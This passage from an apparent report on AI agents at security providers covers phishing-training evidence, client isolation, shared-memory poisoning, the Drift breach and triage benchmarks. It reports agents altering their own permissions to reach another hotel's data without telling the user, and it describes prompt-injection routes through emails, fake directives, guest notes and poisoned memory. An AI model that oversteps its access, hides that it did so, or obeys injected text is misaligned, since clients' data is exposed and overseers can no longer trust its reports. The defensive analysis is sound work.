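Neither figure was measured against a control group, and a large sample doesn't make up for that. An employer could send the hospital's vacation message in January and its Outlook message in December and record a 95% improvement even if its employees had learned nothing. KnowBe4 may well choose its messages more fairly, but a before-and-after figure can't show whether it does. Unlike Grimes, Proofpoint, whose platform ran the hospital's simulations, called the results "not only unsurprising but also predictable" given research on learning.

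An even less encouraging newer study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), examined 17 simulations sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one message, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Most of the gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson *raised* the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that making a mistake without consequences emboldens people.

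Everyone who clicked also saw the lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of clicking from that of the lesson, and its estimates depend on a statistical model rather than on random assignment. Still, repeat clicking was strongest when successive messages used similar tricks, and KnowBe4's phishing agent deliberately selects the type of attack an employee tends to fall for. Lessons that marked the warning signs on the email slightly increased repeat clicking, and KnowBe4's coaching tips also point out the signs an employee missed. Lessons that explained how to report a message did better.

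### A trial that would settle the claim

KnowBe4 could test its claim properly, because most of its clients haven't started using the orchestration agent. It could recruit willing clients and randomly choose half to switch it on immediately, while the rest keep their existing programme for a year. It should assign whole clients rather than individual employees, because colleagues in different groups could warn one another.

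The study should measure an outcome the agent can't influence. After six and twelve months, outside researchers would send both groups the same messages, which they had written themselves and kept out of the risk score. They would count how many employees clicked, entered a password or reported the message. Where clients' mail systems keep the records needed, they could also count responses to real phishing emails. Adding a third group that received simulations without lessons would show whether the lessons help.

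The trial would need many employees, but only a small share of KnowBe4's clients. Suppose 14% of employees click under the existing programmes and the agent lowers this by 1.7 percentage points, as the lessons did at the hospital. If individual employees were assigned at random, about 6,000 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Assigning whole clients would require more people, because employees of the same client tend to resemble one another. With 200 employees per client and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the number needed would be multiplied by 1 + 199 × 0.01, or almost 3. Each group would then need about 18,000 employees, or 90 clients. The two groups together would include 180 clients, about 0.25% of KnowBe4's total.

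### A lesson that seems to have done harm

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021) reports a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees of one company. Employees in one group who fell for a simulated phishing email saw a page of advice with an optional exercise, while another group got no training. In the trained group, 801 people fell for two or more emails, against 647 in the untrained group. Ho and colleagues, summarising the same trial, say that the trained employees failed at a significantly higher rate. One possible explanation is that some of them thought the page meant the company had protected them from a real attack.

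Probably nobody would have stopped this by reading the page. A specialised company had designed it according to published guidelines, so a security manager or personnel department would have had every reason to approve it. A later approval step, in which someone has to look at results from an untrained group before the lesson goes to everybody, would have caught the harm.

The provider has to measure the effect of lessons shared between clients. A client with 200 employees could never detect an effect of one or two points, while KnowBe4 could find it within weeks. Automation makes this check more urgent. Marner reports that orchestration raised the share of failures followed by a remedial lesson from under 1% to 26%, which is good only if the lessons work better than the one in Lain's trial.

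### Messages that need a person's judgement

KnowBe4 always bars the phishing agent from a topic labelled "Controversial", and the client can't lift the ban. Its guide doesn't define the label, and a message can cause distress without being controversial. For example, the agent could send the accountant an email headed "Changes to your role" just before her firm announces redundancies. Anyone in the personnel department would have stopped the email, but the agent has no information about the redundancies.

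Realistic tests tend to use such subjects. The two most successful messages at the hospital were about vacation policy and the dress code, and another was about evacuating a building. Someone who knows the workforce should therefore approve the permitted topics and be able to suspend simulations after a death or during an emergency.

Reading every message is less practical. If a client's 1,000 employees each get one personalised test a month, spending 30 seconds on each message would take more than eight hours a month. Reading a random sample of 50 would take 25 minutes, but if 1% of the messages are unacceptable, the sample has only a 40% chance of containing one. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the topic rules.

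Another agent makes deepfake videos of a client's executives to show employees how convincing an impersonation can be. KnowBe4 (2026) limits these videos to scripts it has written, which should prevent anyone from using a video to order a payment. The agent clones the executive's voice from a video the client submits. In its description, KnowBe4 doesn't explain how it confirms that the executive agreed, so the client should get written consent that also covers what happens to the recording when the executive leaves.

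Simulated phone scams have looser controls. An agent can generate a voice that imitates an executive or an assistant, and the client can edit the script freely. The script should get the same approval as the video, or arguably a stricter one, because the employee on the phone doesn't know the call is a test.

A flawed template or instruction could also reach many clients' employees at once. By default the agent spreads each client's tests over seven days, so an administrator who notices a problem early can cancel the rest. But this doesn't limit how many clients a fault reaches at the same time. If the same fault affected 1,000 clients with 200 employees each, roughly 29,000 people could get the message on the first day, unless KnowBe4 had first tried the change on a few clients.

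### When managers see the scores

KnowBe4 provides a report in which managers can look up risk scores by an employee's name or job title. The score is a poor basis for judging anyone's work, even where the law on monitoring employees permits that use. It depends partly on which products the employer has bought, and new employees have a higher score for up to 90 days. Employees also take different tests, with harder messages going to those who do better, so two people's failures aren't directly comparable.

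Some recorded failures aren't the employee's mistakes. In two of the early months at the hospital, a wrong setting let Microsoft's software open links in some of the simulations, so the researchers removed clicks from Microsoft's network addresses before counting mistakes. A KnowBe4 client can also delete false failures, but only if somebody notices them, and neither the client nor the employee can see the raw data behind a score.

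Punishing employees who fail would also eventually affect most of the workforce. At the hospital, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight rounds, and the share was still rising at the end. An employee who has seen a colleague disciplined over a simulation may hesitate to admit clicking on a real attack, which delays the SOC in locking the account. The hospital assured employees that their results would not affect their employment.

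## Keeping each client's data and authority separate

An agent investigating the accountant's login has to read her firm's logs and may have to disable her account to lock out the intruder. It doesn't need access to the data or accounts of the provider's other clients. Shared software has long had a standard way of keeping clients separate, but it works less well when a language model chooses whose data to request.

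### The usual check and its hidden assumption

Suppose a provider keeps all its clients' login records in one database. A program that wants the accountant's records sends a request naming her firm. The service confirms that the program may see that firm's data, then returns only the rows with the firm's label. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, point out that this check assumes the program's code determines which client it names, though engineers rarely state this assumption. It holds for ordinary programs, so an attacker who wants another client's data has to change the code or steal the program's credential.

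When an agent makes the request, the model generates the client's name as part of its output, so anything it has read can affect which client it names. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe an indirect form in which the attacker places the instructions in documents, emails or tool output instead of addressing the model directly. A security agent can't avoid such text, because attackers write many of the emails and file names it has to inspect. The intruder in the accountant's mailbox could leave a message telling the agent to fetch another client's login records for comparison. If the agent obeys and its credential covers that client, the check passes and the service returns the records.

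A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions. The classic remedy is to make the program keep track of whose authority it is using. According to Baig and colleagues, this fails for a language model, which receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An instruction to request only one client's data is more text in that stream, and testing can't guarantee that the agent will always follow it. An agent that passes 1,000 tests without an error could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

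### What one credential can reach

Baig and colleagues express the exposure as a formula:

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over every client *t* in *E*(*p*)

Here *p* is whoever holds the credential, *E*(*p*) is the set of clients the credential covers, and Rows(*t*) is client *t*'s data. The symbol ⋃ combines those clients' data into one set. A single successful injection can therefore expose the data of every client the credential covers, whichever one the agent was working for.

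A hypothetical provider has 5,000 clients with 200 employees each. If the agent's credential covers every client, one malicious email in the accountant's mailbox puts the login records of a million people within reach. If the credential covers only her firm, that number drops to 200. The provider can limit access further by issuing a credential for one client and one case, which replaces Rows(*t*) with the records the case needs, perhaps the accountant's own logins and mail rules for the past 30 days. The formula gives an upper limit because an outside attacker still has to get the data out, for instance through a tool that sends email.

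Filters that look for injected instructions reduce how often an attack succeeds, but they don't change how much data a successful attack can reach. Suppose one in 1,000 of a provider's investigations contains an injection aimed at other clients' data, and a filter stops 99.9% of them. At Arctic Wolf's volume of 200,000 investigations a week, 200 a week would contain an injection and 0.2 would get past the filter, or about ten a year. Each of those ten could expose all 5,000 clients if the agent held the broad credential, but only one case if its credential covered only that case.

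An ordinary program should choose the client, because it can do so without reading anything an attacker wrote. Each alert arrives through a log feed that belongs to one client, so the program can identify the client from the feed. It can then issue a credential for that client and case, start the agent with that credential, and cancel the credential when the case closes. The program is still a valuable target because it can create credentials for all 5,000 clients, but instructions in an email can't make it do so.

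Narrow credentials make it harder to search across clients. An agent with access to one firm can't check whether the São Paulo address has appeared at any other. The provider can instead run 5,000 separate searches, each with its own credential and each returning only a count, and have an ordinary program add up the results.

The formula is about reading data, but the same reasoning applies to authority to act. After one injection, an agent could disable accounts at any client its credential covers. An automation layer like Critical Start's would be a sensible place to restrict each action to a specific client and account.

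### Taking the choice away from the model

The remedy in *The Stochastic Deputy* starts with the tool's interface. A tool for fetching login records would have fields for an account and a date range but none for the client, so even a model thoroughly misled by an attacker couldn't use it to request another client's records.

The service still has to determine whose records to return, and it does this from a signed token. An identity system lists the permitted clients in the token and signs it with a private key. Changing the list invalidates the signature, and the agent can't produce a new one without that key. The service ignores any claim about identity elsewhere in the request.

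The filter that restricts results to those clients sits below the agent and its tools. If every tool applied its own filter, a programmer who forgot one would expose all clients' data without causing an error. In the stronger version, the database itself applies the filter and rejects any query that would bypass it. In the weaker version, a single software module adds the filter to every query, but code that bypasses the module can read everything. The system that Baig and colleagues studied runs the weaker version in production because the stronger one requires database changes that need separate approval.

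That system manages hotel bookings, and it shows how a correct filter can still leak data. Hotels on the system share a registry of guests, so a booking at one hotel may point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst case the researchers found, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's records. A query restricted to one hotel's bookings could therefore return names and telephone numbers from another hotel's records unless the filter also covered the linked table. A security provider could have the same problem with a contractor who holds accounts at three clients.

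Reusing database connections is another risk. Software often keeps a connection open to save time, but a connection that still carries the previous client's permissions will return that client's data without raising an error. The hotel system opens a new connection for every request. Opening one took about 0.64 seconds on the network the researchers used.

Even when all of this works, it only confines the agent to the clients on its credential. If the credential lists 5,000 clients, the agent can access all 5,000 while working for only one. A provider therefore needs narrow credentials as well as a safe interface.

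### What agents did in 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested the interface on eight configurations of language models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. Each agent had a task at one hotel and a credential that covered three. Some agents used a tool with a hotel field and the usual check, some used a tool with no hotel field, and some had the field, the check and a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The researchers judged the results from the server's log rather than from the agents' accounts.

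In one kind of trial, the user made an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison.

| Set-up | Trials | Agent tried to get the other hotel's data | Agent got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual check | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel field | 56 | 24 | 12, none through the tool |
| Usual check plus instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The usual check stopped none of the 26 attempts, which shows that it can't distinguish a legitimate comparison from a theft. The credential covered the other hotel, and a real manager might well want such a comparison, so the result doesn't mean that 26 attackers succeeded. At a security provider, an analyst with access to every client could make the same request for good or bad reasons.

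Other trials used cruder attacks. One was a message disguised as a system directive, and another was an instruction in a guest note that the tool returned. Under the usual check, 46 of 132 such trials leaked data. An older, smaller GPT model and Gemini each obeyed the fake directive in all 18 of their trials, while Claude and three newer GPT models never did. A provider could therefore become much more or less vulnerable by changing models. In the other two set-ups, the same attacks leaked nothing in 108 trials, but those trials used only Claude and the newer GPT models.

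The standing instruction looks as effective as removing the field, but there is less evidence for it. The newer GPT models had declined the comparison even without the instruction, so their 15 trials are little evidence of its effect. The better evidence comes from Claude, which fetched the data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. Even so, a failure rate of up to about 18% could plausibly produce no failures in 18 trials.

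When the tool had no hotel field, it never accepted a request for another hotel's data, but 12 of the 56 agents still got the data by using general-purpose computer access to change their own permissions. They could do this because the test stored each agent's permitted hotel in a place that the agent could alter. Eleven of the 12 ran on Gemini and one on the older GPT model. None mentioned this in its answer to the user. The researchers' first detector caught only five of the 12, and they found the others by checking which permissions were in force at each request.

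A signed credential should block this route. The live hotel system rejected all the forged and altered credentials the researchers sent it, but the researchers didn't repeat the agent trials there. Claude made no escapes in 15 trials with computer access or in 15 without it, so access alone doesn't explain the escapes. A provider can control what an agent can reach more easily than it can predict which models will try to escape, so an agent that only needs to query logs shouldn't have general access to the computer it runs on.

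The experiment comes from the hospitality business, and three of the four researchers work for the company that runs the system. The experiment's leak rates may not apply to security agents, which read far more hostile text. The usual check should still be weak for those agents, because its weakness depends on who chooses the client, not on what the data describe.

### When a search ignores permissions

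Agents also search collections of documents, such as old case notes, where no one names a client. Arceo and Narsing (2026) explain in *Securing the Agent* that these searches rank documents by relevance to the question, and the top result may belong to another client.

The test used three invented clients and 300 documents. Without a permission filter, 98–100% of searches aimed at another client's documents returned at least one. With the filter, none did, and 90 attempts at prompt injection also failed. The model could still follow the injected text, but the search gave it nothing from other clients to reveal. Both researchers work for Red Hat and were testing software they promote, so the finding of zero leaks deserves an independent check, though the mechanism is simple.

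The timing of the filter matters too. Some systems search everybody's documents for the best matches, then remove those the agent may not see. This keeps other clients' data out but can leave almost nothing. In the Red Hat test, the share of relevant documents that such a search found fell from 100% with 100 pieces of text to 0.2% with 50,000. If a provider's search fetched the 25 best matches from 5,000 clients with equally relevant notes, a note from the accountant's firm would appear, on average, once in every 200 searches. The agent would nearly always conclude that the firm had no history of such logins, and might misjudge the alert. Filtering during the search avoids this, if the database supports it.

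### What agents remember from other clients

A provider may want some information to cross between clients. Agents keep nothing from one case to the next unless software saves notes for them. A shared memory is a store of these notes that several agents can write to and search. For example, if an agent at the accountant's firm saves a note that the intruder gave the forwarding rule a distinctive name, an agent at another client can recognise the same intruder at once. Notes can also save work on harmless alerts, such as those from nightly backups. The provider could measure the benefit by withholding the notes in a random half of cases and comparing the verdicts.

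The same note might reveal that the accountant's firm suffered a break-in, how long it went unnoticed and whose account the intruder used. Removing names may not be enough, because "a Leeds accountancy firm with two IT staff" could identify the firm to a competitor that uses the same provider. The competitor might read the note without attacking anything, if an agent included it when explaining one of the competitor's own alerts.

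Shared memory can also spread an attack. Gaire and colleagues describe malicious text that persists across tools, sessions and agents. An intruder at one client might get an agent to save a note that logins from a certain network are harmless. If agents at every client trust that note, the intruder can attack all of them from that network, even after someone deletes the original message. Narrow credentials don't prevent this when the agents on every case can read and write the same memory.

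Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a working memory service called MemClaw, which divides each client's agents into groups called fleets. An agent can keep a note private, share it with its fleet or share it with the whole client. Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, the company behind the service.

In the first experiment, 24 agents in four fleets searched for eight secret notes. Of the 192 searches, 164 should have found nothing, but 72 of those returned the secret, a leak rate of 43.9%. All the agents belonged to one client, so this rate doesn't measure leakage between clients. A second experiment, also inside one client, tested whether agents could find facts that another fleet had saved for its own use. None of the 80 searches found any, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.6%.

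The second experiment's finding of zero leaks is less reassuring because the first experiment also tested access between fleets and did find leaks. Only 20 of the first experiment's 164 forbidden searches came from agents in the same fleet as the secret, so even if all 20 leaked, at least 52 of the 72 leaks must have crossed from one fleet to another. The paper doesn't explain why the second experiment found none. Margalit and colleagues expect the service to reject requests that would leak data between clients, but they leave measuring this to future work.

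They also found a flaw when agents fetched a note by its identification number instead of searching for it. The service identified the agent but checked only whether it belonged to the right client, so an agent could read another fleet's note without the required permission. Caura.ai fixed this within a day, and the service refused all 36 forbidden requests in a repeat test. If a provider had kept all its clients' notes under one account, with a fleet for each client, the flaw would have let one client's agents read another client's notes.

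Correcting a bad note was harder than it should have been. The researchers submitted 400 notes in contradictory pairs, and the service rejected 206 of them, mostly because they looked like duplicates. "Logins from this network are harmless" and "Logins from this network are not harmless" are worded almost identically, so a duplicate filter could discard the correction and keep the mistake. When the service accepted both notes in a pair, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. In another experiment, it could also trace every chain of notes back to its origin, which would help a provider find everything a poisoned note had influenced.

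A cautious provider would keep each client's notes private by default, in storage that only that client's credential can open. The shared store would hold entries with fixed fields, such as a hostile network address, a type of attack and a date. Most of the danger comes from free text, which can contain a client's secrets or an attacker's instructions. Leaving it out loses some useful lessons, but an address and a type of attack are often enough to start a search at other clients.

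### How one chatbot's credentials opened hundreds of companies

In August 2025, thieves used credentials from Drift, an AI chatbot, to take data from many of the companies that had installed it. The sales-software company Salesloft makes Drift, which talks to visitors on company websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, which lets one application use another without a password.

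Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys. Salesforce accepted the tokens as it was meant to, and the thieves didn't exploit a flaw in it. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that the victims included Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and other security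 companies.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its own case. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several days working out what was there. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but didn't say in the alert it published that day that anyone had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 23 August, eleven days after the first login, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim. How soon a provider must tell its clients about such a theft depends partly on their contract.

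None of these accounts attributes the breach to prompt injection or to anything the chatbot's model did. The reach formula still applies, because a credential opens the same data whether a thief steals it or misleads the agent that holds it. But the formula counts only the data that a credential opens directly, and that data can contain other credentials. Cloudflare found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers had apparently pasted them while asking for help. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. A security provider's logs and case notes may contain similar secrets, which the provider should remove before agents or thieves can read them.

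The breach also shows that separate credentials don't protect clients from one another if a thief can collect them all from one place. Each Drift customer had authorised its own connection, but Salesloft's systems held the tokens for all of them, and the intruders obtained them together.

Shorter token lifetimes would help. If the intruders had all the tokens by the end of June, replacing them every week would have made the stolen ones useless before August, provided the intruders couldn't also get the new ones. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce records every week. It also recommends accepting such credentials only from expected network addresses. Some of the stolen tokens were refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens, so a provider has to limit refresh tokens too.

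Narrower permissions reduced the damage in one part of the attack. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Within each company, they could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift.

Clients can limit their exposure if they can revoke a provider's access without waiting for the provider, as Cloudflare did when it disabled Drift's account. Losing a website chatbot does little harm, but a client that cuts off its security provider also loses its overnight monitoring. With separate credentials for reading logs and for disabling accounts, the client could revoke the more dangerous power to disable accounts while the monitoring continues.

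## How several agents reach a verdict, and where they err

An agent with access only to the accountant's firm can still dismiss a real attack on that firm as harmless. Much of the best public evidence on how often this happens comes from Tsegai and colleagues. They tested five ways of using a single language model for triage, traced the mistakes, and designed a system of four cooperating roles to avoid them. Their system missed far fewer attacks, though cooperation between the roles probably explains less of the improvement than one would expect from the design.

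### A recorded attack with hidden answers

The test, called ALERT-BENCH, uses a public set of logs in which other researchers had already marked which events belonged to an attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, a working SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts about both the attack and ordinary activity. They sampled 1,247 of those alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

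An agent starts with one alert and no other evidence. It can list other alerts from the same rule or computer, search for a user name or network address, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It then escalates or closes the alert and gives its reasons. The correct answers stay hidden until scoring. Some earlier tests give the model preselected evidence, so it doesn't have to decide what to look up, which is a hard part of the real job.

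### Five ways to use one model

All five approaches ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same alerts and tools. Some of the counts below are calculated from the study's scores.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | False escalations, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
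| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the previous result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best and cost the least. It used about 5,100 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments that models process and companies charge for). Chain-of-Verification used about 33,400 and missed the most attacks.

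The five approaches often missed different attack alerts, and only 26 of the 225 were missed by all five. A provider could therefore reduce the missed share to 11.6% by running all five and escalating an alert whenever any of them did. But this would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (14%).

### How the investigations went wrong

The researchers examined all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring faults.

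Agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. A search can also come back empty because it was too narrow. If an agent looks for the São Paulo address over too short a period, it can miss everything the intruder did.

Empty searches seem to contribute to these mistakes. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated nearly the same number, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did much worse overall, apparently because it ended up with no records far more often. Attacks that leave few records may also be harder to recognise, so the empty search needn't be the cause of every such mistake.

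A provider would have trouble noticing this habit. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks, so closing the alert was right 82% of the time. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, closing it would be right about 99.9% of the time, and someone checking a random sample of closed alerts would probably see nothing wrong.

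The second fault appeared when a model reviewed its own verdict while it could still see its earlier reasoning. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine erred towards escalating, with false escalations rising from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification erred towards closing, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record and was only reinterpreting what it already had.

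Work outside security partly supports moving the review into a fresh session. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. A review in a fresh session scored 0.286, and a second review in the original session scored 0.217. But a single review in the original session scored 0.271, close enough to the fresh-session score that the difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence against repeated self-review than for fresh sessions. Song also excluded one run whose records couldn't be verified.

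Finally, the agents didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. They made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a closure as before an escalation, depending on the approach. In four of the five approaches, they made fewer successful searches before closing, which may be partly because attacks leave more to find. Closing an alert should require more evidence than escalating it, because only an escalated alert is sure to get another look, but none of the five approaches required this.

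### One alert through four roles

The four-agent triage design addresses these faults by assigning the investigation, the objection and the decision to separate roles. The roles communicate through a ledger, where they can add entries but can't change or delete them. The accountant's impossible-traveller alert illustrates the procedure here, with some invented search results.

The Strategist decides what to look up, and the Executor runs each search and writes the result into the ledger. The Executor is an ordinary program without a language model, so only the other three are agents in the usual sense. It records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for one that found nothing. The Strategist first requests the account's logins over the past 30 days, and the search finds two earlier logins from abroad. The Strategist then requests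 a search for logins to any other account from the São Paulo address, which finds nothing.

The Strategist must commit to a thesis after at most five searches. A thesis consists of a proposed verdict, the ledger entries that support it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the Strategist proposes with confidence 0.7 that the login is harmless, because the accountant has logged in from abroad before.

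The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that something important is missing. Here it points out that both earlier foreign logins came from the accountant's own laptop, while this one came from a device new to the account. It also points out that nobody has checked what the session did next.

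The Judge then weighs the thesis and the objection against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close the alert, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. Here it has neither, so it asks for another round and tells the Strategist to look for changes to the mailbox after 18:40. The Executor finds the new rule forwarding messages about invoices, the Strategist changes its thesis, and the Judge escalates the alert. The Judge can order at most two extra rounds and must give a verdict at the end of the third round overall.

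### What the extra agents contributed

With the same model and the same 1,247 alerts, the four-agent design missed seven attack alerts (3.1% of the attack alerts) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. It ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The accountant's case makes the reviewers look better than the full results do. With GPT-4.1, all 1,247 investigations ended in the first round, so the Judge never asked for more evidence. It overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. In one case, the Strategist was 95% confident that seven mail logins in three minutes were an attack. The Adversary replied that they looked like a mail program reconnecting, and the Judge agreed.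 The reviewers never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close.

The low rate of missed attacks must therefore come from the Strategist and how it searches. The researchers also removed roles one at a time on a smaller set of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The results fit this explanation.

| Roles, besides the Executor | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | False escalations, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
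|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, mainly because false escalations rose from one to nine. This was the only removal with a statistically significant effect on F1. An agent whose job is to object seems poorly suited to making the final decision. The experiment doesn't show that the Adversary helps, and a provider could save more than half the tokens by dropping it.

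The Strategist alone missed 7% of attack alerts, while Direct-Prompt had missed 40% of those in the larger set using a similar number of tokens. The Strategist's instructions may account for much of this difference. They describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision, call for other searches when the first ones find little, and state that the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack for scans and other single-step events. The study reports no trial in which Direct-Prompt received the same instructions. Such a trial would require few resources and would show how much of the gain a provider could get by rewriting one agent's instructions.

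Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a more general reason for caution. They gave single agents and several multi-agent designs equal allowances of tokens for reasoning about general-knowledge questions. Except at the smallest allowance, the single agents did as well or better. The theoretical argument is short. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything a single agent can read and *M* is the set of messages that several agents derive from it, then

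*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information from the original record but can't add to it.

This holds for an agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent designs to catch up when long or noisy material causes a single agent to overlook things, and security logs are long and noisy. The failures of self-review suggest that GPT-4.1 fell some way short of using its material perfectly. Extra tokens alone can't explain the four-agent design's results, since Chain-of-Verification used almost as many and did far worse.

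The reviewers did reduce false escalations. Without the Judge's 31 reversals, the design would have escalated 43 harmless alerts instead of 12. The full design took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109 per alert, compared with $0.016 for Direct-Prompt. At Arctic Wolf's 200,000 investigations a week, that would be about $21,800 a week instead of $3,200. If cost is proportional to tokens, the Adversary and the Judge add roughly $0.09 per alert, or $3.60 for each false escalation they prevented in the test. They would save the provider money if an analyst needed ten minutes to dismiss each false escalation and cost more than about $22 an hour.

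### Earlier designs

*CORTEX*, from October 2025, divides the work by type of alert and has no agent whose job is to object. For the accountant's alert, its agents would follow a procedure for impossible travel, which compares the distances and times between recent logins and allows for explanations such as a VPN. An alert may match several procedures, and *CORTEX* escalates it if any one of them results in a recommendation to escalate.

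On investigations from working security operations centres, *CORTEX* reached an F1 of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent. However, it used 23,600 tokens per alert instead of 4,152 and took a median of 152 seconds instead of 45. That is slow for an attack in progress, but much shorter than leaving an alert in a queue overnight. Because *CORTEX* used nearly six times the tokens, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from specialised roles and how much from more computation. The paper doesn't report recall or the size of its test set, and four of its seven authors work for the company Fluency Security.

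Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, used separate calls to a model to plan searches, summarise the results and give a verdict. Without the searches, none of the four models they tried recognised the attack in any run. With them, the models recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs. The comparison shows that searching helped, but not whether separate roles did, because the version without roles couldn't search. They also invented the alert and ran each model 100 times on the same half-hour of logs, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle 100 different alerts.

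GPT-5-mini identified the attack in every run, but it also labelled the harmless case "uncertain" in every run. If analysts must review uncertain alerts, the model would have saved them no work.

### One attack, mostly scanning

Of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 220 came from two rules that detect a web server rejecting faulty requests. The intruder triggered them by scanning the site for hidden pages and weaknesses. No harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 220 attack alerts, missed five and made no false escalations. The four-agent design did worse on all of these counts.

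Only someone who knew the answers could have chosen that script, and it would fail at any client whose ordinary visitors trigger the same errors. But its success means the benchmark can't reliably distinguish an agent that investigates well from one that merely treats web-server errors as suspicious. Only five alerts came from other stages of the attack, three from scans for running services and two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. The four-agent design caught one of them, and the researchers rightly say five alerts are too few to support a conclusion.

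The researchers also adjusted the agents' instructions on another 170 alerts from the same recording, so the advice about scans may suit this attack unusually well. A test on a second recording, with the instructions unchanged, partly reduces this concern. That recording included password cracking and data theft, and 20 of its 337 alerts came from the attack. The design caught 19 of the 20 and made two false escalations. The Judge again removed false escalations, seven this time. Catching 19 of 20 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 76% to 99%, and the researchers didn't run the five single-model approaches on this recording.

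Counting alerts also exaggerates how many attacks an agent would miss. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and even Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them, so an analyst would very likely have noticed the intruder. The accountant's intruder might raise only one or two alerts, so missing one could mean missing the attack. The study can't measure how often that would happen.

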